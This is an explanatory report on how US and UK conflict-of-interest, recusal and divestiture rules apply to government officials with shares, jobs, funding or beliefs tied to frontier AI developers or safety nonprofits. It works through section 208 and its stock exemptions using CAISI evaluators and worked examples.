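# Conflict-of-Interest and Recusal Rules for Government Officials Tied to AI Developers or AI Safety Funders

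## The officials, their ties and the rules that apply

Conflict-of-interest rules limit what public officials may own, earn and work on when their decisions could affect their private interests. The rules are general and mostly older than the AI industry. They now matter to it because a few public bodies test, buy and restrict the most capable AI models, and recruit specialists from the companies that build the models and the charities that warn about them.

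The companies are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and a few others. The charities are safety nonprofits, which do research, advocacy or training on the risks of advanced AI. Their money often comes from safety funders, philanthropies that pay for this work, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). People from both groups have knowledge that governments badly need. They also bring shares, ties to former bosses and settled opinions, and somebody has to decide which of those should keep an official out of which decisions.

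### A few offices and a small pool of staff

The main US testing office is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has had three names in three years. Commerce created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Tech Policy Press saw as part of the tech industry's comfortable position under President Trump. In September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October, the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

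CAISI has tested and researched models under all three of its names, and it works by agreement with the developers. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate models before release. No law requires developers or the rest of the government to act on its findings.

Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Like CAISI, it tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers, but it is much bigger. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted a federal loan too, which brings CAISI's 2026 budget to about $15 million, and put AISI's budget at almost six times that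 and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply an AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has closer links to the top of government, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

The Pentagon deals with the same companies as a customer. Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, which insisted on limits to military use of its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump and War Secretary Pete Hegseth retaliated by trying to cut off the company's business. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

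A small number of government offices deal with a few AI companies, and few people have the skills to work in either. Government pay limits make recruitment harder. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a new PhD joining an AI company often earns twice the pay cap for most government workers, and a senior researcher often earns at least five times the cap. Some top researchers also own equity in private companies, which complicates hiring them.

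CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as CAISI's director, but then gave the job to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. According to Mitchell, Commerce changed its mind while Burns was still in onboarding. Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy to Anthropic. Neither account mentions a conflict-of-interest rule, so someone can evidently lose a post over a tie to a developer without any ethics official being involved.

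Fall resigned as head of CAISI after three months. Axios identified NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as the acting head. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

### What officials could decide by late 2026

Until June 2026, developers decided for themselves when to release a model and who got it first, so a CAISI evaluator with a conflict of interest could have skewed a report but not stopped a release.

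On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. As written, the order is voluntary, and under one clause it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

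Ten days later Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and waited for approval before releasing it more widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and draws the conclusion in its title. The centre is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, but its inference is persuasive, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best models will not treat an official request as optional. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was choosing which organisations got early access. A White House official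 replied that it does not approve private companies' releases.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished its testing framework in August without publishing it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's analysis, still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has access to it. This secrecy is a particular problem for conflict-of-interest rules, because outsiders who do not know who takes part in a decision cannot tell whether the right people stayed out of it.

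Public information so far suggests that the testers did not make the decision. According to Transformer, the move against Mythos and Fable came out of a struggle among people the president listens to, including the former AI czar David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. Control has since shifted further towards the White House. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the White House's science and cyber directors.

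Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in early 2026, so an official who can hold back one of its models for a month can greatly change the value of people's investments, possibly including the official's own.

### Five kinds of tie

The law treats different kinds of ties very differently, but discussions of "industry ties" or "ties to the safety movement" usually group them together. This section covers each kind separately, using an invented official as an example.

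1. Shares. A CAISI evaluator spent four years at a frontier developer and still owns the stock she earned there.
2. Former or future employment. A Pentagon contracting officer left a frontier developer eight months ago, sold every share, and would like to go back one day.
3. Outside pay. A part-time White House adviser keeps a consulting contract with a developer. (It could as easily be a stipend from a safety funder.)
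4. A career in safety nonprofits. A team leader at AISI worked for ten years at organisations that live on Coefficient Giving's grants. She owns no AI shares, and none of those organisations pays her now.
5. Belief. A Commerce Department lawyer signed an open letter calling for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. He has never worked in the field or taken money from anyone in it.

An official who thinks that any regulation of AI hands the future to China also has an ideological tie, in the same sense as the lawyer. Critics of the safety movement and critics of the industry each tend to notice such ties only on the side they criticize.

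An official can have several ties at once. A researcher who leaves a developer for CAISI may own its stock, deal with former colleagues who still work there, and hold strong views about the technology. Each of these needs to be addressed separately, because selling the stock does not change the relationships with former colleagues.

### Remedies, and the difference between actual and apparent conflicts

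Four terms recur in every system of rules. Disclosure means telling the government, and for some posts the public, what one owns, earns and does outside the job. Recusal means staying out of an official matter because of a tie to it. Divestiture means selling or otherwise giving up a holding to remove a conflict. A waiver is written permission to take part in a matter despite a financial interest that would otherwise require recusal.

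An evaluator who owns stock in an AI developer first discloses it so that an ethics official can deal with it. She can then keep the stock and stay out of work that affects the company, sell it and do her whole job, or ask for a waiver, which leaves the conflict in place because the government has decided that it wants her anyway. Recusal removes little of her work in an office that regulates hundreds of companies, but it can remove much of what she was hired to do in an office that tests the models of five or six, especially since a test of a rival's model may also affect the value of her stock.

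The nonprofit veteran and the lawyer have far fewer options, because nobody can sell a career or a belief. The remaining options are to disclose it, to recuse, or to decide that it is not a conflict.

An actual conflict exists when an official's duties and private interests collide, as they would if the evaluator tested her old company's model while holding the company's stock. She would have the conflict even if she were fair, because the rules concern her position rather than her motives. An apparent conflict exists when outsiders could reasonably doubt an official's impartiality, whether or not the official has a forbidden interest. The contracting officer has an apparent conflict because he worked for the bidder eight months ago, even though he has sold all his holdings.

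The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* directs officials to avoid even the appearance of breaking the law or the ethics rules, as judged by "a reasonable person with knowledge of the relevant facts". Because this person is assumed to know the facts, a suspicion does not count if learning that the official had sold the shares would dispel it, but an embarrassing fact counts even if the public has never heard of it.

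### Where the rules come from

US rules for the executive branch come in three layers, and the top one consists of criminal statutes. Those that apply to all employees cover bribery and illegal gratuities, representing private parties before the government, outside pay for government work, and taking part in matters that affect one's own financial interests. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, which covers the last of these, is the main criminal ban and the one that matters most for shares.

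The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) writes regulations that rank below the statutes and cover gifts, impartiality, job-seeking and outside work. Where no specific rule fits, employees must apply fourteen general principles. Agencies can add stricter rules if OGE agrees. Employees who break the regulations can be disciplined, up to removal from the job, and the employing agency has to start the process. The regulations give private parties no right to sue, so a developer that suspects a CAISI evaluator of favouring a competitor can complain to the agency but cannot enforce the rules in court.

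The bottom layer of rules is the individual ethics agreement, which contains a senior appointee's written promises about what to sell, which positions to give up and which matters to avoid. These agreements apply the general rules to named companies.

Two definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations matter for AI. An "employee" includes a special government employee, a temporary or part-time official, paid or unpaid, who serves no more than 130 days in a year. It also includes people on formal loan from state governments and certain other organisations. A "person" whose interests might create a problem includes nonprofits as well as companies, so AI safety nonprofits are not exempt. Coverage is less clear for some people who work with the government in other ways. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits alongside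 ordinary federal jobs. Guest researchers and collaborators fall under the OGE rules only if their arrangement makes them employees or puts them on formal loan.

The UK relies much more than the US on one senior person's judgment. Ministers, civil servants and political advisers work under codes of conduct, and an appointee's terms of appointment add further conditions. The permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant in a department, agrees how to handle an appointee's conflicts. Conditions such as a sale or a recusal are called mitigations. Bribery is a crime in both countries, but the UK has no equivalent of section 208 for civil servants.

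### Who falls outside the main US ban

Section 208 does not apply to the President, the Vice President, members of Congress or federal judges, because the statute's definitions exclude them. It does not cover congressional staff either, because the ban is aimed at the executive branch. OGE's regulations also exclude the President and Vice President, except for the rules on gifts, which do apply to them.

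Bessent would risk prosecution if he worked on a Super Intelligence Force matter that affected his own shares, but Vance, who also serves on the Force, could do the same without that risk. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which he or his family has invested. Section 208 would not prevent this. The ban also does not cover business leaders who advise a president informally and hold no office.

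Congress decides CAISI's funding and powers. One draft bill, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license the organisations that audit frontier models. A member who owned stock in a developer could vote on that bill, and an aide with the same stock could help write it, without breaking section 208. The House and Senate have their own ethics rules. The bribery statute, unlike section 208, covers members, but owning shares does not violate it because bribery requires a corrupt exchange.

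## The US criminal ban and shares in AI developers

Section 208 covers almost everyone else in the executive branch, from cabinet secretaries to unpaid advisers who serve a few days a year. The statute, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (United States Code, 2009), makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. OGE's regulation on the statute, *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2009), also requires that the matter have a direct and predictable effect on that interest.

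A violation needs every one of these elements, but it does not need bias or profit.

Under section 216 of the same title, an official who breaks section 208 faces a fine and up to a year in prison, or up to five years if she did it willfully. The Attorney General can also sue her, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. The civil penalty in the statute's text is up to $50,000 per violation or the amount she received for the forbidden conduct, whichever is greater. Until 1989, the maximum for every violation was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

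### Taking part

An official takes part personally if she works on the matter herself or actively supervises a subordinate who does. Her part is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if someone else makes the final decision. Recommending, investigating, advising or giving a single approval at a critical step can qualify. Formal responsibility for a matter or knowledge of it is not enough alone.

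The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may tell the investigators whether the agency's staffing ceiling leaves room for new hires, because staffing is peripheral to the investigation. For the same reason, a CAISI administrator who owns stock in an AI developer could probably book computing time for a test of the developer's model. Designing the test or approving the report would not be peripheral. A director who owns stock in the developer would still have a conflict if she gave the test to a deputy and then supervised the deputy.

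### Contracts, rules and broad policy

A particular matter is government business that focuses on the interests of specific people or companies, or of a discrete and identifiable class of them. Some of what officials who work on AI handle clearly fits this definition, and some clearly does not.

CAISI's test of one company's model is a specific-party matter because it is a transaction between identified parties. A Pentagon contract with Anthropic is also a specific-party matter, as was the Commerce Department's decision in June to put export controls on Mythos and Fable.

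A rule requiring every frontier developer to report dangerous capabilities would be a matter of general applicability. It would name no company but would apply to a class so small that most people in the field could list its members. The regulation gives the example of a rule that applies only to meat-packing companies. Section 208 covers such matters as well as contracts and tests. In the late 1980s Congress limited the ban to specific-party matters for staff of the Interior Department and the Indian Health Service, but repealed that exception in 1989.

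Advice on how much the country should spend on basic science affects a large and diverse group of people, so it is not a particular matter, and an official may give it however much AI stock she owns. The same is true of a workplace safety rule that applies to every employer in the country, and presumably of a rule on how all employers may use AI.

A single project can include both particular matters and broader policy work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a proposal for broad health care reform is too general to be a particular matter, but considering and implementing a section of the same bill that limits drug prices is one, because that section focuses on pharmaceutical companies. A national AI strategy would probably divide the same way. An official who owns stock in a developer could work on the strategy's goals for schools and basic research, but she would have to recuse herself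 from discussions about testing frontier models before release.

Executive Order 14409 raises both kinds of particular matter. Writing the criteria for "covered frontier models" is a matter of general applicability because it affects a small class of developers. Deciding whether one company's new model meets those criteria is a specific-party matter. The ban applies to both, but how much stock an official may own and still take part depends on the kind of matter.

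### Financial interests and the effect on them

A financial interest is a potential to gain or lose from the government's action. It can come from sources such as stock, a salary, a debt or a job offer. An official breaks section 208 only if she knows about the interest. If her husband bought shares in a developer without telling her, she can test the company's model without breaking section 208 until she learns about the shares.

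The effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the interest. It is not direct if it depends on speculative or unrelated events, or works only through the general economy. It is predictable if there is a real possibility of a gain or loss of any size.

One of the regulation's examples concerns a government advisory committee member whose university has a contract with a company to help develop a kidney dialysis device. She may evaluate the same company's heart device, because there is no evidence that the committee's verdict would affect the kidney contract. But she may not evaluate the kidney device, because the contract requires the university to do more testing if the committee raises problems. The same reasoning applies to the many AI researchers whose universities have contracts with developers. They may advise the government on a matter involving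 the developer as long as it would not affect the contract.

The test is much stricter for shareholders. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) treats any direct and predictable effect on a company as an effect on its shareholders, whether or not it would move the share price. A $5 million contract would not noticeably move the share price of a company worth more than $1 trillion, but an official who owned the company's stock would still have to recuse herself from the contract, unless her holding was small enough for one of the exemptions.

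OGE also generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as affecting its parent company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so an official who owns SpaceX shares has a financial interest in a test of xAI's models, even if she bought the shares for the rocket business. Minority stakes are less clear. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, but none of them is a parent company in the ordinary sense. Whether a test of the developer's model directly affects the investor would depend on the size of the stake and what was at issue.

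Bonds create fewer conflicts than shares because a bondholder is a lender and gets the same payments whether the company does well or badly. According to the Office of Government Ethics, an official who holds a bond has a conflict only if the matter could affect the company's ability or willingness to repay, or the bond's resale price. A routine test of a company's AI model would rarely affect either.

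### Whose interests count as the official's own

An official cannot avoid section 208 by putting her shares in her husband's name. The statute treats the financial interests of several other people and organisations as if they were hers:

- her spouse and minor children
- her general partners, meaning people who share ownership and liability with her in a partnership
- any organisation she serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
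- anyone with whom she is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about a future job

Section 208 does not cover shares held by an official's parent, sibling, adult child or unmarried partner. Those shares may still raise a question about the official's impartiality, which a separate rule governs.

In a field this small, couples with one partner in government and the other at an AI developer are an obvious problem. A spouse's salary does not automatically disqualify an official. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a Justice Department lawyer works on a case against several companies, one of which employs his wife. She works in an unrelated division, owns no stock and gets no bonus tied to profits. Because nothing suggests the case would affect her job or pay, section 208 does not bar him from working on it, although he must still consider whether people would question his impartiality.

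An official married to an AI researcher is unlikely to fit that example, because AI developers pay much of their staff's compensation in equity. The spouse's shares then give the official the same interest in the developer as if the official owned them.

The rule on general partners matters mainly for officials who come from venture capital. If an official is still a general partner in an investment firm, her partners' personal stakes in AI companies count as hers. An exemption covers a partner's listed securities worth up to $200,000, provided that the partner's ownership is unrelated to the partnership. Former colleagues at an ordinary company are not general partners, however close they are to the official.

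### How much stock an official can keep

Congress lets OGE exempt interests that are too remote or too small to affect an official's integrity. The most important exemptions for AI officials, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, are these:

| What the official owns | Kind of matter | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed stock in the parties | Specific-party | $15,000 in total |
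| Listed stock in companies that are affected but are not parties | Specific-party | $25,000 in total, including any stock in the parties |
| Listed stock in affected companies | General applicability | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of them |
| Sector funds | Any | $50,000 in total across affected funds in the same sector |
| Diversified mutual funds | Any | No limit |

Stock held by an official's spouse and minor children counts towards the limits. If an official and her husband each own $8,000 of a bidder's stock, they own $16,000 together and she cannot evaluate the bid.

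A sector fund concentrates on an industry, such as technology or health care. A diversified fund has no stated policy of concentrating on an industry, a business, a single foreign country or a single US state. Because the definition depends on the fund's policy, not its holdings, a broad US index fund counts as diversified even if AI companies make up a large part of it. An official can own $1 million of such a fund without a conflict. This rule is generous, but a stricter one would disqualify almost everyone with a retirement account.

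The Office of Government Ethics raised the specific-party limit from $5,000 to $15,000 and created the sector-fund exemption in 2002 (*Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, 2002). Inflation has since eroded those amounts considerably.

The limits apply to a holding's current value, not its purchase price. In one of the regulation's examples, an employee monitors a company's contract while owning less than $15,000 of its stock, which then rises to $17,500. Once he knows he is over the limit, he has to recuse himself, get a waiver or sell the excess. He could also avoid the problem by giving his broker a standing order to sell whenever the holding passes $15,000.

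An agency can take these exemptions away from its staff. Under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, they do not apply to holdings that a statute or an agency's ethics rule forbids. The regulation's example is a bank regulator's employee who buys $2,000 of bank stock against her agency's rules and so cannot use the $15,000 exemption. If Commerce banned CAISI's evaluators from owning AI stocks, they would lose the exemptions for those stocks.

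### Private developers and what a listing changes

The small-holding exemptions cover only "publicly traded" stock, meaning stock registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and listed on an exchange, so stock in a private company does not qualify. An official who owns $14,000 of Alphabet stock may test a Google DeepMind model, but one who owns $100 of stock in a private developer needs a waiver to test that developer's model.

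A $100 holding is less likely to sway anyone than a $14,000 one, but a dollar limit is hard to apply to stock that has no daily market price. Private shares also tend to belong to founders, early staff and investors, who have closer ties to the company than someone who bought a few shares through a broker. OGE has applied the public-trading requirement even to very large companies. Its 2024 guide notes that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not qualify as publicly traded, so their securities do not get the small-holding exemptions.

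Until recently this excluded shares in most of the specialist AI companies, but two large listings in 2026 changed that. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, went public in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for two decades. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026), but a confidential filing changes nothing under section 208, and there is no sign that OpenAI's shares have started trading.

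A listing makes small holdings eligible for the exemptions, but it also makes their value volatile. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon. An official's 150 shares would have been worth $12,450 at the offer price, $16,725 at the opening and about $14,250 that afternoon. She could have tested an Anthropic model at the offer price and in the afternoon, but not at the opening. Nobody could run a testing programme on that basis, so an official who wants to rely on the exemption should keep her holding well below the limit.

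A listing mainly helps former staff with large holdings by letting them find a buyer, though even that may take time. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

A smaller exemption lets an official take part in hiring someone who works for a listed company even if she owns the company's stock. A CAISI manager with a large Alphabet holding can therefore interview an engineer from Google DeepMind. If she instead owned stock in a private developer and wanted to hire one of its best researchers, she would have to consider whether losing that researcher would have a direct and predictable effect on the company.

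### A recruit with $4 million in stock

Suppose the CAISI evaluator who spent four years at a private frontier developer has $4 million of vested stock in it, meaning stock she has fully earned and keeps whatever happens to her job. She also owns $12,000 of stock in a listed chipmaker and $40,000 of a technology sector fund. She is single and has no children, so nobody else's shares count towards her limits. CAISI gives her four tasks.

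| Task | $4 million in the private developer | $12,000 in the chipmaker | $40,000 in the sector fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that developer's model | Must recuse | May take part | May take part |
| Test a rival's model | Must recuse if the test would affect her developer | May take part | May take part |
| Draft a rule for all frontier developers | Must recuse | May take part | May take part |
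| Advise on national science policy | May take part | May take part | May take part |

Testing her former company's model is a specific-party matter, with the company as the party. A bad result could lead the company to delay the model or spend money fixing it, and even a small loss counts. The government has already restricted models from two developers, so it might also act on the result. She could argue that a CAISI test has no direct effect on the company, since CAISI cannot block a release and seems to have had little influence over the export controls in June, but this argument is weak. Few ethics officials would let her try it, because the penalty for being wrong is criminal.

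The chipmaker is not a party, and the test would probably not affect it directly. Even if it did, her $12,000 is below the $25,000 limit for affected companies that are not parties. Her holding in the sector fund is below the $50,000 limit for such funds. She does not have to add the two together, because the stock exemptions do not count a mutual fund as a security.

If an official tests a rival's model, the company whose shares she owns is not a party, so the ban applies only if the test would directly and predictably affect that company. The Code of Federal Regulations gives a closely parallel example, in which a member of a Food and Drug Administration committee is reviewing a new lung cancer drug and owns $20,000 of stock in the company that makes the only similar drug. Approval would cut that company's sales. He may take part, but only because his stock is listed and worth less than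 $25,000.

The evaluator's stock is private, so she has no such exemption. If the two companies' models compete for the same customers and the test could delay the rival's release, she has to recuse. Her case for taking part is stronger if the test is pure research that will not influence any release, or if the rival's model does something her company's models do not. AI developers have more competitors than the drug company in the example, so the effect on any one of them is less certain. But only a handful are at the frontier, and they sell similar products. I expect a careful ethics official would keep her out of most tests of rivals' models.

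**Drafting a rule for all frontier developers.** The rule would affect her company as a member of a small class, so her $4 million stake disqualifies her, even though every competitor would bear the same costs. If the rule limited the computing power that developers could use, it might also affect the chipmaker directly. Her $12,000 stake there would still not disqualify her, because the limits for this kind of matter are $25,000 in one company and $50,000 overall.

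She can advise on national science policy while keeping all her holdings, because broad science policy is not a particular matter. She would have to stop if the advice narrowed to something like a subsidy for frontier developers' data centres.

If she sold the $4 million stake, which causes all of her problems, she could do all four tasks and keep her other investments. She would still need to monitor their value, because a 25% rise would bring the chipmaker stock to its $15,000 limit and the fund to its $50,000 limit. The $15,000 limit would matter only if the chipmaker became a party, for example by bidding to supply CAISI with hardware.

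Even if the company were listed, she would have to sell more than 99.6% of her stock to stay within the $15,000 limit. If she could sell only 10% on the first day, as at Anthropic, she would still hold $3.6 million in stock at the end of that day, assuming the price did not move. Until she had sold enough, she would have to recuse herself or get a waiver.

### Options and unvested stock

Many people who leave a developer own other equity besides ordinary shares, such as options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) or stock units (promises to deliver shares later). Some of this equity may still be unvested, meaning the holder gets it only if certain conditions are met, usually staying at the company for a set time.

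All of these can be financial interests, because their value rises and falls with the company's. Unvested equity counts if the official keeps it after leaving the company, or if it goes on vesting while she works for the government, but it stops being a conflict if she forfeits it. Private companies sometimes grant units that turn into shares only when the company lists or someone buys it. An official with such units has a large interest in the company's success and may have no way to sell them. A company that speeds up vesting because someone is joining the government creates another problem under the rules on outside pay.

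Options do not seem to qualify for the small-holding exemptions even after a company lists. The regulation's definition of a security includes common stock, preferred stock and corporate bonds, among others, but not options. The Office of Government Ethics denies the exemptions to futures contracts for the same reason. An official who used to work at Anthropic and holds $10,000 of its stock may be able to test its models, while a colleague with options worth $10,000 may not. Stock units probably fall outside the definition too until the company delivers the shares. If options do not qualify, an official whose only link to a listed developer is a small grant of them has to exercise them and stay under the limit, give them up, recuse or ask for a waiver.

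### When a safety nonprofit's finances count

An official who sits on a safety nonprofit's board, or still works for it, has to treat the nonprofit's financial interests as her own. She could not help decide whether CAISI gives it a contract. She might also have to stay out of work on a rule requiring developers to pay for outside audits, if the nonprofit is one of the few organisations able to do them.

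A nonprofit's mission is not a financial interest. Suppose a nonprofit has campaigned for mandatory testing of frontier models, and an official on its board helps draft the testing rule. Section 208 does not bar her from working on the rule if it would not change the nonprofit's income or costs. The nonprofit may find it easier to raise money after the rule passes, or harder because donors may think the job is done. Either effect is too speculative to count. So is the possibility that the rule hurts a developer, its shares fall, and a donor who holds them gives the nonprofit a smaller grant.

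The nonprofit's investments can also require an official to recuse herself. If the nonprofit is tax-exempt, an official who is its employee or an unpaid member of its board may work on matters that affect its listed stocks, provided that she does not choose its investments and the nonprofit is only an investor in the company or an ordinary customer. The exemption does not cover private stock, so if a donor gave the nonprofit shares in a private developer, an official on its board would have to stay out of that developer's tests. A director of the OpenAI Foundation could not use the exemption even if OpenAI listed its shares, because the foundation controls the company.

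Someone on leave from a safety nonprofit is still in a difficult position if she remains its employee, because its financial interests still count as hers. But the Code of Federal Regulations lets an official on leave from an institution of higher education work on matters of general applicability that affect the institution, as long as the effect on it is not special or distinct. A professor on leave could help write new conditions for all of an agency's research grants, but could not help design a grant programme for jet propulsion research if his university was one of only two or three likely to win the money.

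The exemption does not cover independent nonprofits. An AI safety researcher on leave from a university centre could help write general grant rules that affected the university, but a researcher on leave from a nonprofit could not work on the same rules if they affected the nonprofit's grants. Even the university researcher would have to stay out of a programme in a speciality, such as testing models for biological risks, if few other universities could compete for it.

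A related exemption covers outside experts who serve on federal advisory committees as special government employees. They may work on matters of general applicability that affect their employers, unless the effect on the employer is special or distinct. A safety nonprofit's employee could use the exemption to help develop testing standards for the whole industry, but a developer's employee usually could not, because it does not cover stock in the employer. She would need a waiver unless her shares were listed and within the ordinary limits.

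An official who has completely left a safety nonprofit no longer has to count its finances as hers, even if she spent ten years on salary at organisations that depended on Coefficient Giving's grants. The same is true of someone who has left a developer and kept no financial stake in it. Even a pension from a former employer need not disqualify her. In another of the regulation's examples, an Environmental Protection Agency engineer who is due $500 a month from a waste company's pension plan may check whether the company follows the agency's rules, because nothing suggests that his work would affect its ability or willingness to pay him. But if a nonprofit has agreed to take an official back when her government job ends, she must still count its finances as hers, because she has an arrangement with a future employer.

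## Selling or giving away the shares

An official whose shares would require her to recuse herself from most of her work usually has to give them up. If she needs Senate confirmation, she first promises in writing to sell. She then has about three months to do it and must recuse herself until the sale. She can often defer the tax on the sale.

### The promise and the deadline

An ethics agreement can be spoken or written. Under federal regulations (eCFR), an official can promise to sell shares, resign, recuse, get a waiver or set up a blind trust. A nominee's agreement goes to OGE with her financial disclosure report, and once OGE approves it, she cannot change it without OGE's consent. If their agency asks for an agreement, officials who do not need Senate confirmation, such as CAISI's evaluators, make it with the agency's ethics official.

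The official has three months to do what she promised, starting from Senate confirmation or, if there is no vote, from the date of the agreement. OGE or the agency can allow more time in cases of "unusual hardship". In the regulation's example, an aircraft company officer who is about to join the Defense Department asks to delay selling company stock he recently acquired, because securities law makes officers hand back any profit on stock they sell within six months of getting it. An official whose company will not let her sell could make a similar case.

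Until she sells the shares, section 208 applies in full. In another example in the regulation, a safety board employee owns airline stock and has promised to sell it. She emails her supervisor and subordinates, asking them not to send her anything involving the airline. A CAISI evaluator could send a similar email about her old company's models.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages an official's assets without telling her what it buys and sells. This does little to help an official with a single large holding, because she knows what she put in, and the original shares remain a conflict until the trustee sells them.

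### Putting off the tax

Selling can mean a large tax bill, and Congress did not want that to keep people out of government. Section 1043 of the tax code lets an official defer capital gains tax if she gets a certificate of divestiture from OGE before she sells. OGE issues one if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with the conflict rules, or if a Senate committee has asked for the sale. Special government employees cannot get a certificate, so a part-time adviser who sells her shares cannot defer the tax this way.

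Each certificate of divestiture lists the specific property it covers. One that the Office of Government Ethics (2025) issued to Mike Huckabee, the ambassador to Israel, and his wife includes 865 Amazon shares and 458 Exxon shares. Within 60 days of the sale, the official has to put the proceeds into US government debt or diversified funds. Under the regulation (reproduced by CustomsMobile), the official also can't buy any investment that their own agency forbids.

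Several people who shape AI policy have used these certificates. The Office of Government Ethics index lists two each for Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser. Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, has six.

Suppose an early engineer at a frontier developer paid almost nothing for shares that she now sells for $10 million, so nearly all of the money is gain. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 20%, and a 3.8% tax on investment income brings it to 23.8%. Without a certificate, she owes $2.38 million, before any state tax, and has $7.62 million left to invest. With one, she can defer the tax by putting the whole $10 million into an index fund. If she put in only $9 million and spent the rest, she would owe $238,000 in tax on $1 million of gain.

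She owes the tax when she sells the fund. For tax purposes, her cost is what she paid for the fund minus the untaxed gain, which leaves almost nothing. If she sold it the next day, she would owe the same $2.38 million, but until she sells, she earns a return on that money. If the fund grows by half before she sells, she ends up with $11.43 million after tax, compared with $10.52 million if she had paid at the start. If she keeps the fund until she dies, her heirs may never pay tax on the original gain, because the cost used to calculate tax on an inherited asset is normally reset to its market value at the owner's death.

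Jensen (2017), in *Sales of Property to Comply with Conflict-of-Interest Requirements*, generally defends section 1043 and concludes that its wording does not seem to cover the president. The tax deferral benefits someone with most of her wealth in one AI company, because she can diversify without paying tax first, unlike her former colleagues. But it costs the government less than it seems to, because the government should eventually collect most of the tax, and some good candidates would refuse to sell without the deferral.

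The deferral does not cover everything a developer's staff own. When stock units turn into shares, their value is taxed as pay, even if the official has a certificate.

### Stock that is hard to sell

The three-month deadline suits listed shares, which an official can sell in a day. Private company shares usually come with transfer limits. The company often has to approve a sale, and it may have the right to buy the shares itself by matching an outsider's offer. Many staff can sell only in occasional rounds when the company, or investors it has chosen, will buy shares at a set price. There may be no round within the three months, and former staff may not be allowed to take part.

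Stakes in private investment funds have similar limits. Manzione (2025) describes a typical private equity fund whose investors need the general partner's consent to transfer a stake and cannot withdraw their money early. They have also promised to contribute more cash when the fund calls for it, so an official who wants to leave the fund must find a buyer willing to take on that promise.

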